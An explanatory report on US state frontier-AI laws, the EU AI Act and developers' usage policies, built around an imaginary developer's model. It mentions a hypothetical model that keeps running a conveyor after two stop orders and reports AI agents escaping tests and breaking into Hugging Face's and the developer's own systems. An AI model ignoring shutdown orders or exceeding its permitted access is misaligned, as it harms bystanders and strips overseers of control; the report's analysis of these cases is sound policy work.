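| Monday, 9:30 a.m. | An engineer reads the emails and logs and calls the safety team | Thursday, 9:30 a.m. |
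| Monday, 2:00 p.m. | Safety and legal staff decide that this is a critical safety incident | Thursday, 2:00 p.m. |

The third kind of incident requires only a bodily injury, so one broken arm may be enough. The statutes refer to "loss of control of a frontier model" without specifying whose control, so the customer's arguably counts.

Larkfield should count the reporting deadline from Friday at 7:15 p.m. The agent's job was to read such messages, and this one described an injury and two ignored orders, so a court would probably treat the agent's knowledge as Larkfield's. The same would probably be true if the agent worked for a contractor, since Larkfield would have hired the contractor to receive messages on its behalf.

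A reasonable belief requires much less than proof. This weakens Larkfield's possible reply that a customer's complaint is only an allegation, and that nobody at Larkfield could tell whether the belt had a faulty switch until the engineer saw the logs on Monday. The reply would be good if the customer had written only that Tern was "acting strangely".

The other two weekend times are harder to judge. An unread email doesn't give a company knowledge in the ordinary sense, but a regulator would have little sympathy for a company that left its safety warnings unopened until Monday.

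If the reporting period is read as starting on Friday, the engineer who opens the ticket on Monday morning has less than ten hours left to report to New York and Illinois. California's deadline would be January 23 at the earliest.

If the email also says that the belt is still moving and the staff can't shut it off, the 24-hour deadline could expire on Saturday evening, before anyone in the legal department is back at work. None of the three statutes requires a weekend shift, but Larkfield can't reliably meet that deadline without someone on call.

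The support agent doesn't need to learn the legal definitions. A card beside the screen could list a few questions:

- Is anyone hurt or in immediate danger?
- Did the model keep acting after someone tried to stop it?
- Does the message mention stolen model files, a weapon or an attack on another company?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the agent would phone the person on call, who can decide whether the event is reportable. The agent should also record when they read the message. This system will produce false alarms, including some night-time calls to lawyers. But a missed report could cost a large developer up to $1 million in each state for a first violation.

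### Reports from customers and the public

The warehouse company could also report the incident itself, though it doesn't have to. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential portal for both developers and members of the public, which it describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York must create a similar channel, and so must Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

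Outsiders' reports may get less attention. California and New York officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. An outsider also has less information to report. On July 16, Hugging Face could have described the attack in detail, but it couldn't have said whether a developer's internal use of a model had caused it.

A customer with an urgent problem should therefore contact the developer as well as the state. The developer may be able to stop the model, and a detailed warning makes it difficult for the developer to claim later that it didn't know. The customer's contract may also require it to give notice of an incident.

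Responsibility is less clear if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, for example if the warehouse company's software supplier had given Tern extra training on conveyor controls. When Hochul first signed New York's law, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that developers reporting an incident could qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. They wrote before the March 2026 rewrite, but the amended act still lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm.

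That argument may help Larkfield avoid blame without excusing it from reporting. New York's duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a lightly modified Tern is probably still one of Larkfield's models. Larkfield would be safer reporting on time and explaining the supplier's changes in the report.

### How other laws reached OpenAI's staff

State attorneys general could get involved whether or not the incident was reportable. On August 3, fifteen of them sent a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection, privacy and other laws, and told it to preserve eleven categories of material.

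Several of those categories concern people who did not work on the test. One covers OpenAI's public statements about the intrusion, so the communications department would need to keep its drafts, approvals and messages to reporters. Another covers any staff involved in the listed topics "or with knowledge of" them, and could include personnel files. The attorneys general also asked for records of complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, which might be in a manager's inbox or a support ticket. The IT department would have to turn off any automatic deletion that could destroy these records.

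Although the letter wasn't a court order, American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the attorneys general warned OpenAI of sanctions if it didn't. Seven of the fifteen states sued OpenAI in October over its safety claims, and Florida had already sued over its marketing of ChatGPT.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop hacking tests of this type until it showed it could run them safely. One objection to this request is that a developer that doesn't test for dangerous abilities may release a model without knowing it has them. Their demand to preserve records doesn't create that risk.

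California opened its own formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

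The title of Bonta's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. California mainly alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It says OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If California proves this, the assurances in OpenAI's blog posts and interviews will have harmed OpenAI more than the missing incident report.

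The state also objects that OpenAI answered its investigators with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are allegations, and a company can have legitimate reasons to redact security details. But the dispute shows why legal and communications staff need to agree on what happened before either group describes it. OpenAI has now claimed in a public post that its security team found the activity internally, and California can compare that claim with what the company told investigators.

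### Proposals to close the gap

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

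OpenAI's definition of a serious incident may matter more than the extension to training. It would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify. The definition would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, which California alleges OpenAI's agents also carried out.

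Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, accepted that the protections might be necessary but said the requirements could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller ones. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider more cynically suggested that OpenAI gets to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

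Cost is a stronger objection to a monitoring duty than to a disclosure duty. OpenAI says its new safeguards use meaningful amounts of computing power, which a start-up may struggle to afford. Disclosure costs little, because a developer can simply email the company that its model hacked. California could also limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as it already does with the framework requirement.

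Delangue's proposal addresses the victim's problem more directly. Without compulsory disclosure, the public depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, but nobody outside the industry knows how many other companies kept quiet. Publishing every detail immediately could help other attackers, but notifying the victim privately would avoid most of that risk.

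OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left lawmakers little time to act. Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED after the intrusion that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. By September he was arguing that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, Pho reported.

Newsom responded with a September 18 order telling state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). An executive order can't change SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, so adding intrusions like July's would probably take another act of the Legislature. New York's new office may be able to act faster by issuing regulations.

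## What the EU AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose AI model to document the model for the businesses that build on it, and to keep the documentation up to date. By contrast, California, New York and Illinois give a frontier developer's customers no right to information about incidents or the model.

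Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system at work. A downstream firm can be either. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on a rented model, the developer is the model's provider and the bank is the chatbot's provider. If the bank's staff only use a chatbot that another company sells, the bank is a deployer.

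The European rules reach many more developers than the American ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, a developer also has to assess and reduce "systemic risk". According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to reach it. Neither threshold depends on the developer's revenue.

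Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027 at the earliest, but left the duties in Article 53 unchanged.

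### What the documentation contains

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information developers must give companies that build on their models. The second column below is an estimate of who at those companies would use each item.

| What the developer must document | Who might use it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system that can include the model | Product, legal |
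| Acceptable use policies | Legal, sales, support |
| Release date, distribution methods and licence | Purchasing, legal |
| How the model works with outside hardware and software, and which software versions matter | Engineering, IT |
| Architecture and number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | Engineering |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Engineering, product |
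| Instructions, tools and infrastructure for building the model into a product | Engineering, support |
| Where applicable, the type and origin of the data for training and testing, and how the developer curated it | Legal, privacy, press |

The documentation must also give the downstream firm "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the firm to meet its own duties under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. This could require more than the information listed in Annex XII. For example, a company that makes software for German hospitals might need to know how often the model misreads German medical terms. Annex XII doesn't mention error rates, but the company could argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations.

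Test results are the biggest omission from the information developers must give downstream companies. A developer has to record its testing process and results in a separate technical file, but it has to share that file only with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and with national authorities that request it. A downstream company that wants to know how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon may therefore learn more from the system card the developer publishes to comply with California law.

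Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk. A start-up that builds on a small open model therefore gets the model's weights and whatever documentation the developer chose to publish.

### Requests, deadlines and trade secrets

The duty covers companies that "intend to integrate" a model, so a purchasing department can ask for the documentation before it signs a contract. A company that only uses a finished product has no such right under Article 53 and would have to ask the seller, who could ask the developer.

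The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds a procedure for requesting information. Developers that sign its transparency chapter promise to publish a contact for these requests. If a downstream firm needs further information to understand the model or comply with the law, the developers promise to supply it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

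Sales and support staff will probably receive many of these requests, since customers tend to write to the people they know. Suppose a software company asks its account manager at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, what data Larkfield used to test Tern. If the account manager replies with a link to the product page and closes the ticket, Larkfield may break its promise before anyone in the legal department sees the question. Larkfield could avoid this by telling its sales staff how to recognize these requests and where to send them.

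Trade secrecy can limit how much detail a developer gives. The AI Act requires developers to provide the documentation "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but it doesn't specify how to settle a conflict between disclosure and that protection. The most sensible reading is that a developer may answer in general terms or ask for a confidentiality agreement, but can't leave out a required item. For example, a developer could describe some of its training data as "public web pages and licensed news archives", which gives the type and origin of the data without revealing which publishers it paid. Refusing to describe the data at all would be hard to justify.

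A downstream firm that gets a poor answer from a model's developer can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the office has opened a special channel for these complaints, which may concern a model's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The firm can't claim damages under the AI Act itself.

California, by contrast, makes developers publish their transparency reports and frameworks, so anyone can read the same documents as the largest customer. But it doesn't require developers to answer customers' follow-up questions. In Europe, customers can request details relevant to their own products, while the public is guaranteed only a summary of the training data.

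Publication is better for exposing false safety claims because outsiders can compare the documents. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could hardly have happened if OpenAI had shared its framework and system card only with customers under confidentiality agreements. The European approach is better for a company with an unusual product, because a general report would not answer its questions. Downstream firms that operate in both places can use both approaches, and American firms that sell AI products in the EU also have rights under Article 53.

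### Who is responsible for systemic risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. It calls for them to define responsibilities at every level of the organization, from the board to the teams that do the work.

The Code describes one arrangement that would satisfy this commitment. A board committee oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates, and assign parts of that job to the managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. That executive can't also run research or product development, so the person who questions a launch isn't also responsible for delivering the product on time. An internal or external auditor tells the board whether the system works.

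A head of product could therefore be responsible for managing a catastrophic risk without technical training in it. Under the Code, developers should also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work, which involves the finance and personnel departments.

Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The phrase sounds vague, but the Code gives examples of what it might involve:

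- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- employees can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- pay and promotion don't reward people for taking excessive risks;
- anonymous surveys show that staff understand the framework and feel able to raise concerns;
- the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

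Personnel and internal communications staff would do most of this. The promise not to retaliate covers any worker with reasonable grounds for the report, which makes it wider than California's whistleblower chapter. A press officer or support agent wouldn't have to prove that managing risk was part of their job. But the Code lists these measures as signs of a healthy culture and doesn't require every one, so an employee would be unwise to rely on them as legal protection.

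Marketing and sales have no specific role in the chapter. The closest provision requires developers to give responsibility to "relevant operational teams", and a developer could reasonably count a launch team as one.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list, published in August 2025, had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

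A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A firm building on OpenAI's model can cite the 14-day promise, while a firm building on Meta's or xAI's can rely only on the general duty in Article 53, which has no deadline.

### When a modified model has a new provider

A company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, limit this to modifications that lead to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission decides this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification took more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's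 Legal Edge, 2025).

The test is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose Tern has 400 billion parameters, and Larkfield trained it on 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 400 billion × 100 trillion = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

One-third of that is 8 × 10^25. The table applies the same formula to three companies that modify Tern.

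| Modification | Extra computing | Share of Tern's training | Provider of the modified model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer trains Tern on 600 million tokens of its claims records | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.0006% | No |
| A translation company adds 2 trillion tokens in less common languages | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2% | Probably not |
| A software company adds 35 trillion tokens of code and engineering documents | 8.4 × 10^25 | 35% | Presumably yes |

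The insurer could repeat its training 50,000 times and still be below the limit. The software company would have to document its changes and the new data it used, but not redo Larkfield's documentation. The software company's modification alone exceeds 10^25 operations, so it should also expect to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

Whether the translation company counts as a provider depends on how much computing power Larkfield used to train the original model, which Annex XII doesn't require Larkfield to disclose. If a company modifying a model with systemic risk can't know or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The translation company used more than that. A customer can therefore become a provider because the developer didn't disclose its figure, so it would be sensible for the customer to ask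 for the number, or at least a range, before it starts training.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A company might use a few thousand examples to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, at almost no cost. That could increase the risk far more than training it on 35 trillion tokens of engineering documents. The guidelines partly allow for this, because the one-third test is only a presumption and a smaller modification could still count as significant. But firms have no comparable figure for deciding when removing safeguards makes them providers.

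A downstream firm can also become a provider without modifying the model. The developer normally keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In that case, the downstream firm takes on the provider's obligations for the model if it sells the product there. A purchasing department should check the licence for such an exclusion, because the firm would then have to give the authorities documentation about a model it didn't train.

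### Could a customer inherit the American threshold?

The US state laws add the computing power used to modify a model to the amount used to train the original, instead of comparing the two. Tern was over the 10^26 threshold before the insurer modified it, so the insurer's version is a frontier model too.

That doesn't necessarily make the insurer a frontier developer, because California also considers how much computing power a company has used or intends to use. The insurer's 1.4 × 10^21 operations are about 1/70,000 of the threshold. Even the software company, which the EU would presumably treat as a provider, is below it, at 8.4 × 10^25 operations.

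A court would probably count only the computing power that a company itself used to fine-tune a model. A lawyer could argue that the company also inherits the computing power used in the original training run, because SB 53 measures a developer's use by referring to the definition of a frontier model, which counts that run. The wording gives this argument some support, but the results would be absurd. Every company that fine-tuned Tern would become a frontier developer, and an insurer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a frontier AI framework because it had adjusted a model to read claims forms.

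That reading leaves a gap, however. Suppose a small laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26, and another company adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so under California's law the model might have no frontier developer. The EU has no such gap, because the laboratory's model had already passed the EU's threshold for systemic risk before the other company modified it.

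New York's law has the same gap, and Illinois's looser wording supports the argument for inheritance slightly better. The California Department of Technology could suggest a clearer rule in its January recommendations. Until the law changes, a company planning an expensive modification should keep a record of how much computing power it used.

### Staff training and labels for AI-generated content

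Two articles of the AI Act bind downstream firms directly, even if the developer has met its own obligations. Article 4 covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognize its risks. Article 50 covers transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content.

The Omnibus weakened Article 4. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *Article 4* page. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. The EU explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

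*AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the new duty doesn't require employers to have a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer, or to guarantee what any individual knows. The regulator does recommend keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm. For a marketing team, a reasonable start would be an hour of training on how the company's image generator works, when it makes mistakes and what needs a label. The team's outside agency should attend if it uses AI on the company's behalf.

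Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. It affects a marketing team's work more directly, though some of its duties fall on the team's software suppliers.

| What the team does | What Article 50 requires | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an AI video of a real athlete praising a product | A visible disclosure that the video is artificial | The company, as deployer |
| Adds a chatbot to the company's website | A design that tells people they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious | The chatbot's provider, which may be the company itself |
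| Uses an AI tool to write product descriptions | A machine-readable mark in the tool's output | The tool's provider |
| Publishes an AI-written article on vaccine safety that nobody has reviewed | A disclosure that AI generated the text | The company, as deployer |
| Uses cameras to read shoppers' emotions and choose advertisements | A notice to the shoppers | The company, as deployer |

The vaccine article would need no label if a person had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception doesn't cover videos or images. The rule on deepfakes applies even if nobody meant to deceive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which discussed the Commission's draft guidelines. The definition of a deepfake covers existing objects and places as well as people, so a realistic AI image of a hotel's swimming pool could need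 a label.

Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Deployers had no such grace period. Companies that sell email and marketing software with built-in generative AI may count as providers, according to the trade site emailexpert, in which case the software company must add the marks, not the marketers who use its product. A marketing team should still ask its supplier how the marks work, since editing or converting a file could remove them.

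Both rules can apply to American companies if people use their AI's output in the EU. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Marketing copy can also change the legal status of a downstream firm's own product, because the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" partly by its "promotional or sales materials". Suppose a company builds a note-taking assistant on Tern, and its salespeople start telling customers that the assistant can rank job applicants. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, so the sales pitch could subject the assistant to much stricter rules from December 2, 2027, even if its code hasn't changed.

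### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

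The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

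OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This category fits the Hugging Face intrusion much more closely than anything on California's list of critical safety incidents.

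*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. This monitoring involves the staff who enforce usage policies and answer customers' reports, as well as engineers.

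Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

An investigation would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents at all, and the companies have a strong argument if the models were unreleased. But the exemption wouldn't cover tests of a model that a company had already released, and it excludes "testing in real world conditions". An accidental escape onto another company's servers isn't obviously a real-world test, since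 nobody planned it as one. The Commission's better argument may be that developers must assess systemic risks arising from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release.

Losing the model would matter more to downstream firms than a fine on the developer. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission hasn't announced such a step against either company. If it withdrew a model, a bank whose customer chatbot ran on that model would have to find a replacement, even though the bank had broken no rule.

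## How developers pass safety limits to customers through usage policies

A business is more likely to lose access to a model under its contract than because a regulator withdraws the model. The usage policy in that contract extends safety limits to downstream firms that the three state laws do not regulate.

### From statute to contract

California's SB 53 addresses customers' use of a model only through the developer. The developer must publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. A large developer must also follow its own framework, which covers measures to reduce dangers found in its tests.

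Training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires nothing from customers, but some other mitigations need their agreement. A developer that searches a customer's prompts for signs of weapon-making, or closes the account when it finds them, risks breaking its own contract unless the terms allow it.

The phrase "generally applicable" seems to exclude deals with individual customers. Anthropic tailors its restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI grants "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners. On the statute's plain wording, neither company has to list these arrangements in a transparency report, so the public can read a rule without learning which customers are exempt from it.

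Usage policies are older than the frontier AI laws. OpenAI's record of changes to its policy goes back to 2021, and Google last modified its own in December 2024, nine months before California's legislature passed SB 53. SB 53 made it riskier for a large developer to ignore some of these terms. A term is probably one of them if deleting it would make a promise in the developer's safety framework false.

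| Contract term | Would a framework depend on it? | Other reasons to have it |
|---|---|---|
| No help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Yes, if the framework promises safeguards against misuse | Criminal law, reputation |
| No bypassing the model's safeguards | Yes, for the same reason | Protects the service |
| The developer may store and check prompts | Yes, if the framework promises monitoring | Catches fraud and spam |
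| No training of rival models on the outputs | Partly | Protects the developer's business |
| No gambling or sexual content | No | Reputation, other laws |
| Private arbitration of disputes | No | Saves the developer time and publicity |

The ban on training rival models is the hardest to classify. It addresses a real danger, but a commercial motive better explains its scope. In the version that took effect on November 20, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) justify the ban on safety grounds, because training on a model's outputs can copy its abilities without its safeguards. Yet the ban covers only models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's, even though a model that doesn't compete with them could be just as dangerous.

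The distinction matters when a large customer negotiates. A developer can give up its arbitration clause for a big enough deal, but before it agrees not to monitor a customer, its lawyers need to check what the developer has promised in its framework.

### What the three developers prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest. Anthropic's current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

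| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans work on weapons of any kind, including making germs or chemicals deadlier | Bans developing, buying or using weapons, including biological, chemical and nuclear ones | Names no weapons, but bans help with terrorism, violence and illegal acts |
| Hacking | Bans malware and unauthorized break-ins; allows security testing with the owner's permission | Bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" and unsolicited safety testing | Bans malware and phishing |
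| Infrastructure | Bans disrupting power, water, transport and similar systems | Bans automating high-stakes actions there without human review | Bans disrupting other people's infrastructure or services |

A Google customer who asked for help with a nerve agent would still break the ban on illegal activities, but the shorter wording gives a downstream firm's lawyers less to copy when they write rules for their own customers. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

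All three policies go well beyond catastrophic risk. If a personnel department uses Anthropic's Claude to rank job applicants, it must have a qualified person review the ranking before anyone acts on it, and it must tell the applicants that AI was involved. SB 53 requires neither. Anthropic also has rules for machinery that can injure people, and specifically mentions conveyors. Someone must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and its limits on speed and force must not depend on the model. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had had such a rule, the warehouse company whose belt broke a worker's arm would have needed a way to stop the belt without relying on Tern.

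### What customers owe for their own users

A company that builds a product on another developer's model is usually responsible to that developer for how people use the product. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer is responsible for all activity on its account and must cooperate when Anthropic reasonably asks who it is and what it is doing. If one of the customer's users breaks the usage policy and an outsider sues Anthropic over it, the customer must defend the case and pay any judgment. The contract caps most liability at a year's fees, but the cap doesn't apply to this obligation.

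OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 similarly made customers promise not to "permit End Users" to break its policies. A newer version has applied since January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI's supplementary *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a true flow-down clause. A customer that uses OpenAI's synthetic voice tool must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not remove the markers that show this, and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) are broader, making a developer who builds on its Gemini models responsible for how "anyone you share it with" uses the generated content.

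Some downstream firms pass this on with little more than a list of links. The software vendor IPsoft tells its customers that the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere "may apply" to their use of its AI features. The notice is honest, but it leaves a client's staff to read four policies and work out which one covers the feature they are using.

### Monitoring and suspension

Developers enforce these terms by monitoring what customers send. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, the company keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to look for violations. Automated systems scan them, and authorized employees may read what the systems flag. Google may then email the customer or limit or suspend its access. For serious violations, Google may close the customer's access to Gemini and other Google services. A suspended customer gets a link to appeal.

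Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users has broken the usage policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

The most contested monitoring term of 2026 was Anthropic's data retention rule for "Covered Models", which the company designates when a model's abilities cross certain thresholds. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default. Some businesses, particularly those that handle confidential records, had agreed with Anthropic that it would not keep their prompts, but its *Service Specific Terms* override such agreements for Covered Models. Anthropic says on its *Covered Models* page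 that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, someone planning an attack might ask twenty harmless-looking questions over two weeks.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers objected and that by September Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement. Its new system will let businesses keep the monitoring data on cloud servers they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the generally available Covered Models for internal work without Anthropic storing their data, though automated checks still run on every request. Customers can therefore change a safety term when enough of them complain, but Anthropic may withdraw the temporary arrangement.

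### Identity checks and restricted access

Some customers have to prove who they are before they can use a model, or before the developer will relax its safeguards.

| Check | Who has to act | What the developer asks for | What a customer loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organization verification | The business that holds the account | Legal name, address and tax number, an individual's identity, or both | The models, features or programs that require it |
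| Identifiers for end users | The business, for each of its users | A stable code that needn't reveal the user's name | The chance to have one user blocked instead of the whole account |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity and life sciences programs | Users whose legitimate work the safeguards block | Proof that they meet the program's criteria | The adjusted safeguards, but not ordinary access |
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Organizations that want its restricted models | Approval as a partner | Mythos, though they can still use the Fable models |
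| Looser safety settings on Gemini | The business that builds the app | Google's review, in some cases | The looser settings |

Much of this work is administrative. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* page tells businesses to enter their details exactly as they appear in official records, so an engineer who wants access to a new model may have to ask the finance department for a tax number.

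OpenAI began verifying organizations in 2025 using government-issued IDs, each of which could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI said it was responding to a small minority of developers who broke its policies. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) suggested that it may also have wanted to stop rivals from copying its models. The checks extend beyond catastrophic risk. A customer's post, *Organization verified but require a verification*, quotes an error message requiring verification for an image generator, and OpenAI now requires business verification for advertising.

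A refusal can be hard to challenge. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a customer's complaint about being turned away after passing the ID check, with no reason given and no second try. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't want to reveal to a possible fraudster.

Losing a place in a restricted program could be expensive for a security company. The company would keep the ordinary model, but that model's safeguards might block the simulated attacks its clients pay for, while an approved competitor could still run them. Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access to these programs, and any notice it gives depends on the program's terms.

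### A marketing agency and one restriction

Suppose a marketing agency builds a copywriting tool on Tern, Larkfield's frontier model, and sells it to 40 clients, including a pest-control company. The tool sends whatever a user types to Tern, so an employee hired to write leaflets can ask the model about anything. An employee at the pest-control company asks it how to make a fumigant deadlier to people.

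Larkfield has promised in its framework to detect and stop attempts to use its models for chemical weapons, and it bans such use in its usage policy. The agency accepted that policy when it opened its account. The pest-control company has no contract with Larkfield, and a policy that claims to cover "end users" may not bind a company that never agreed to it. The agency therefore needs a clause of its own:

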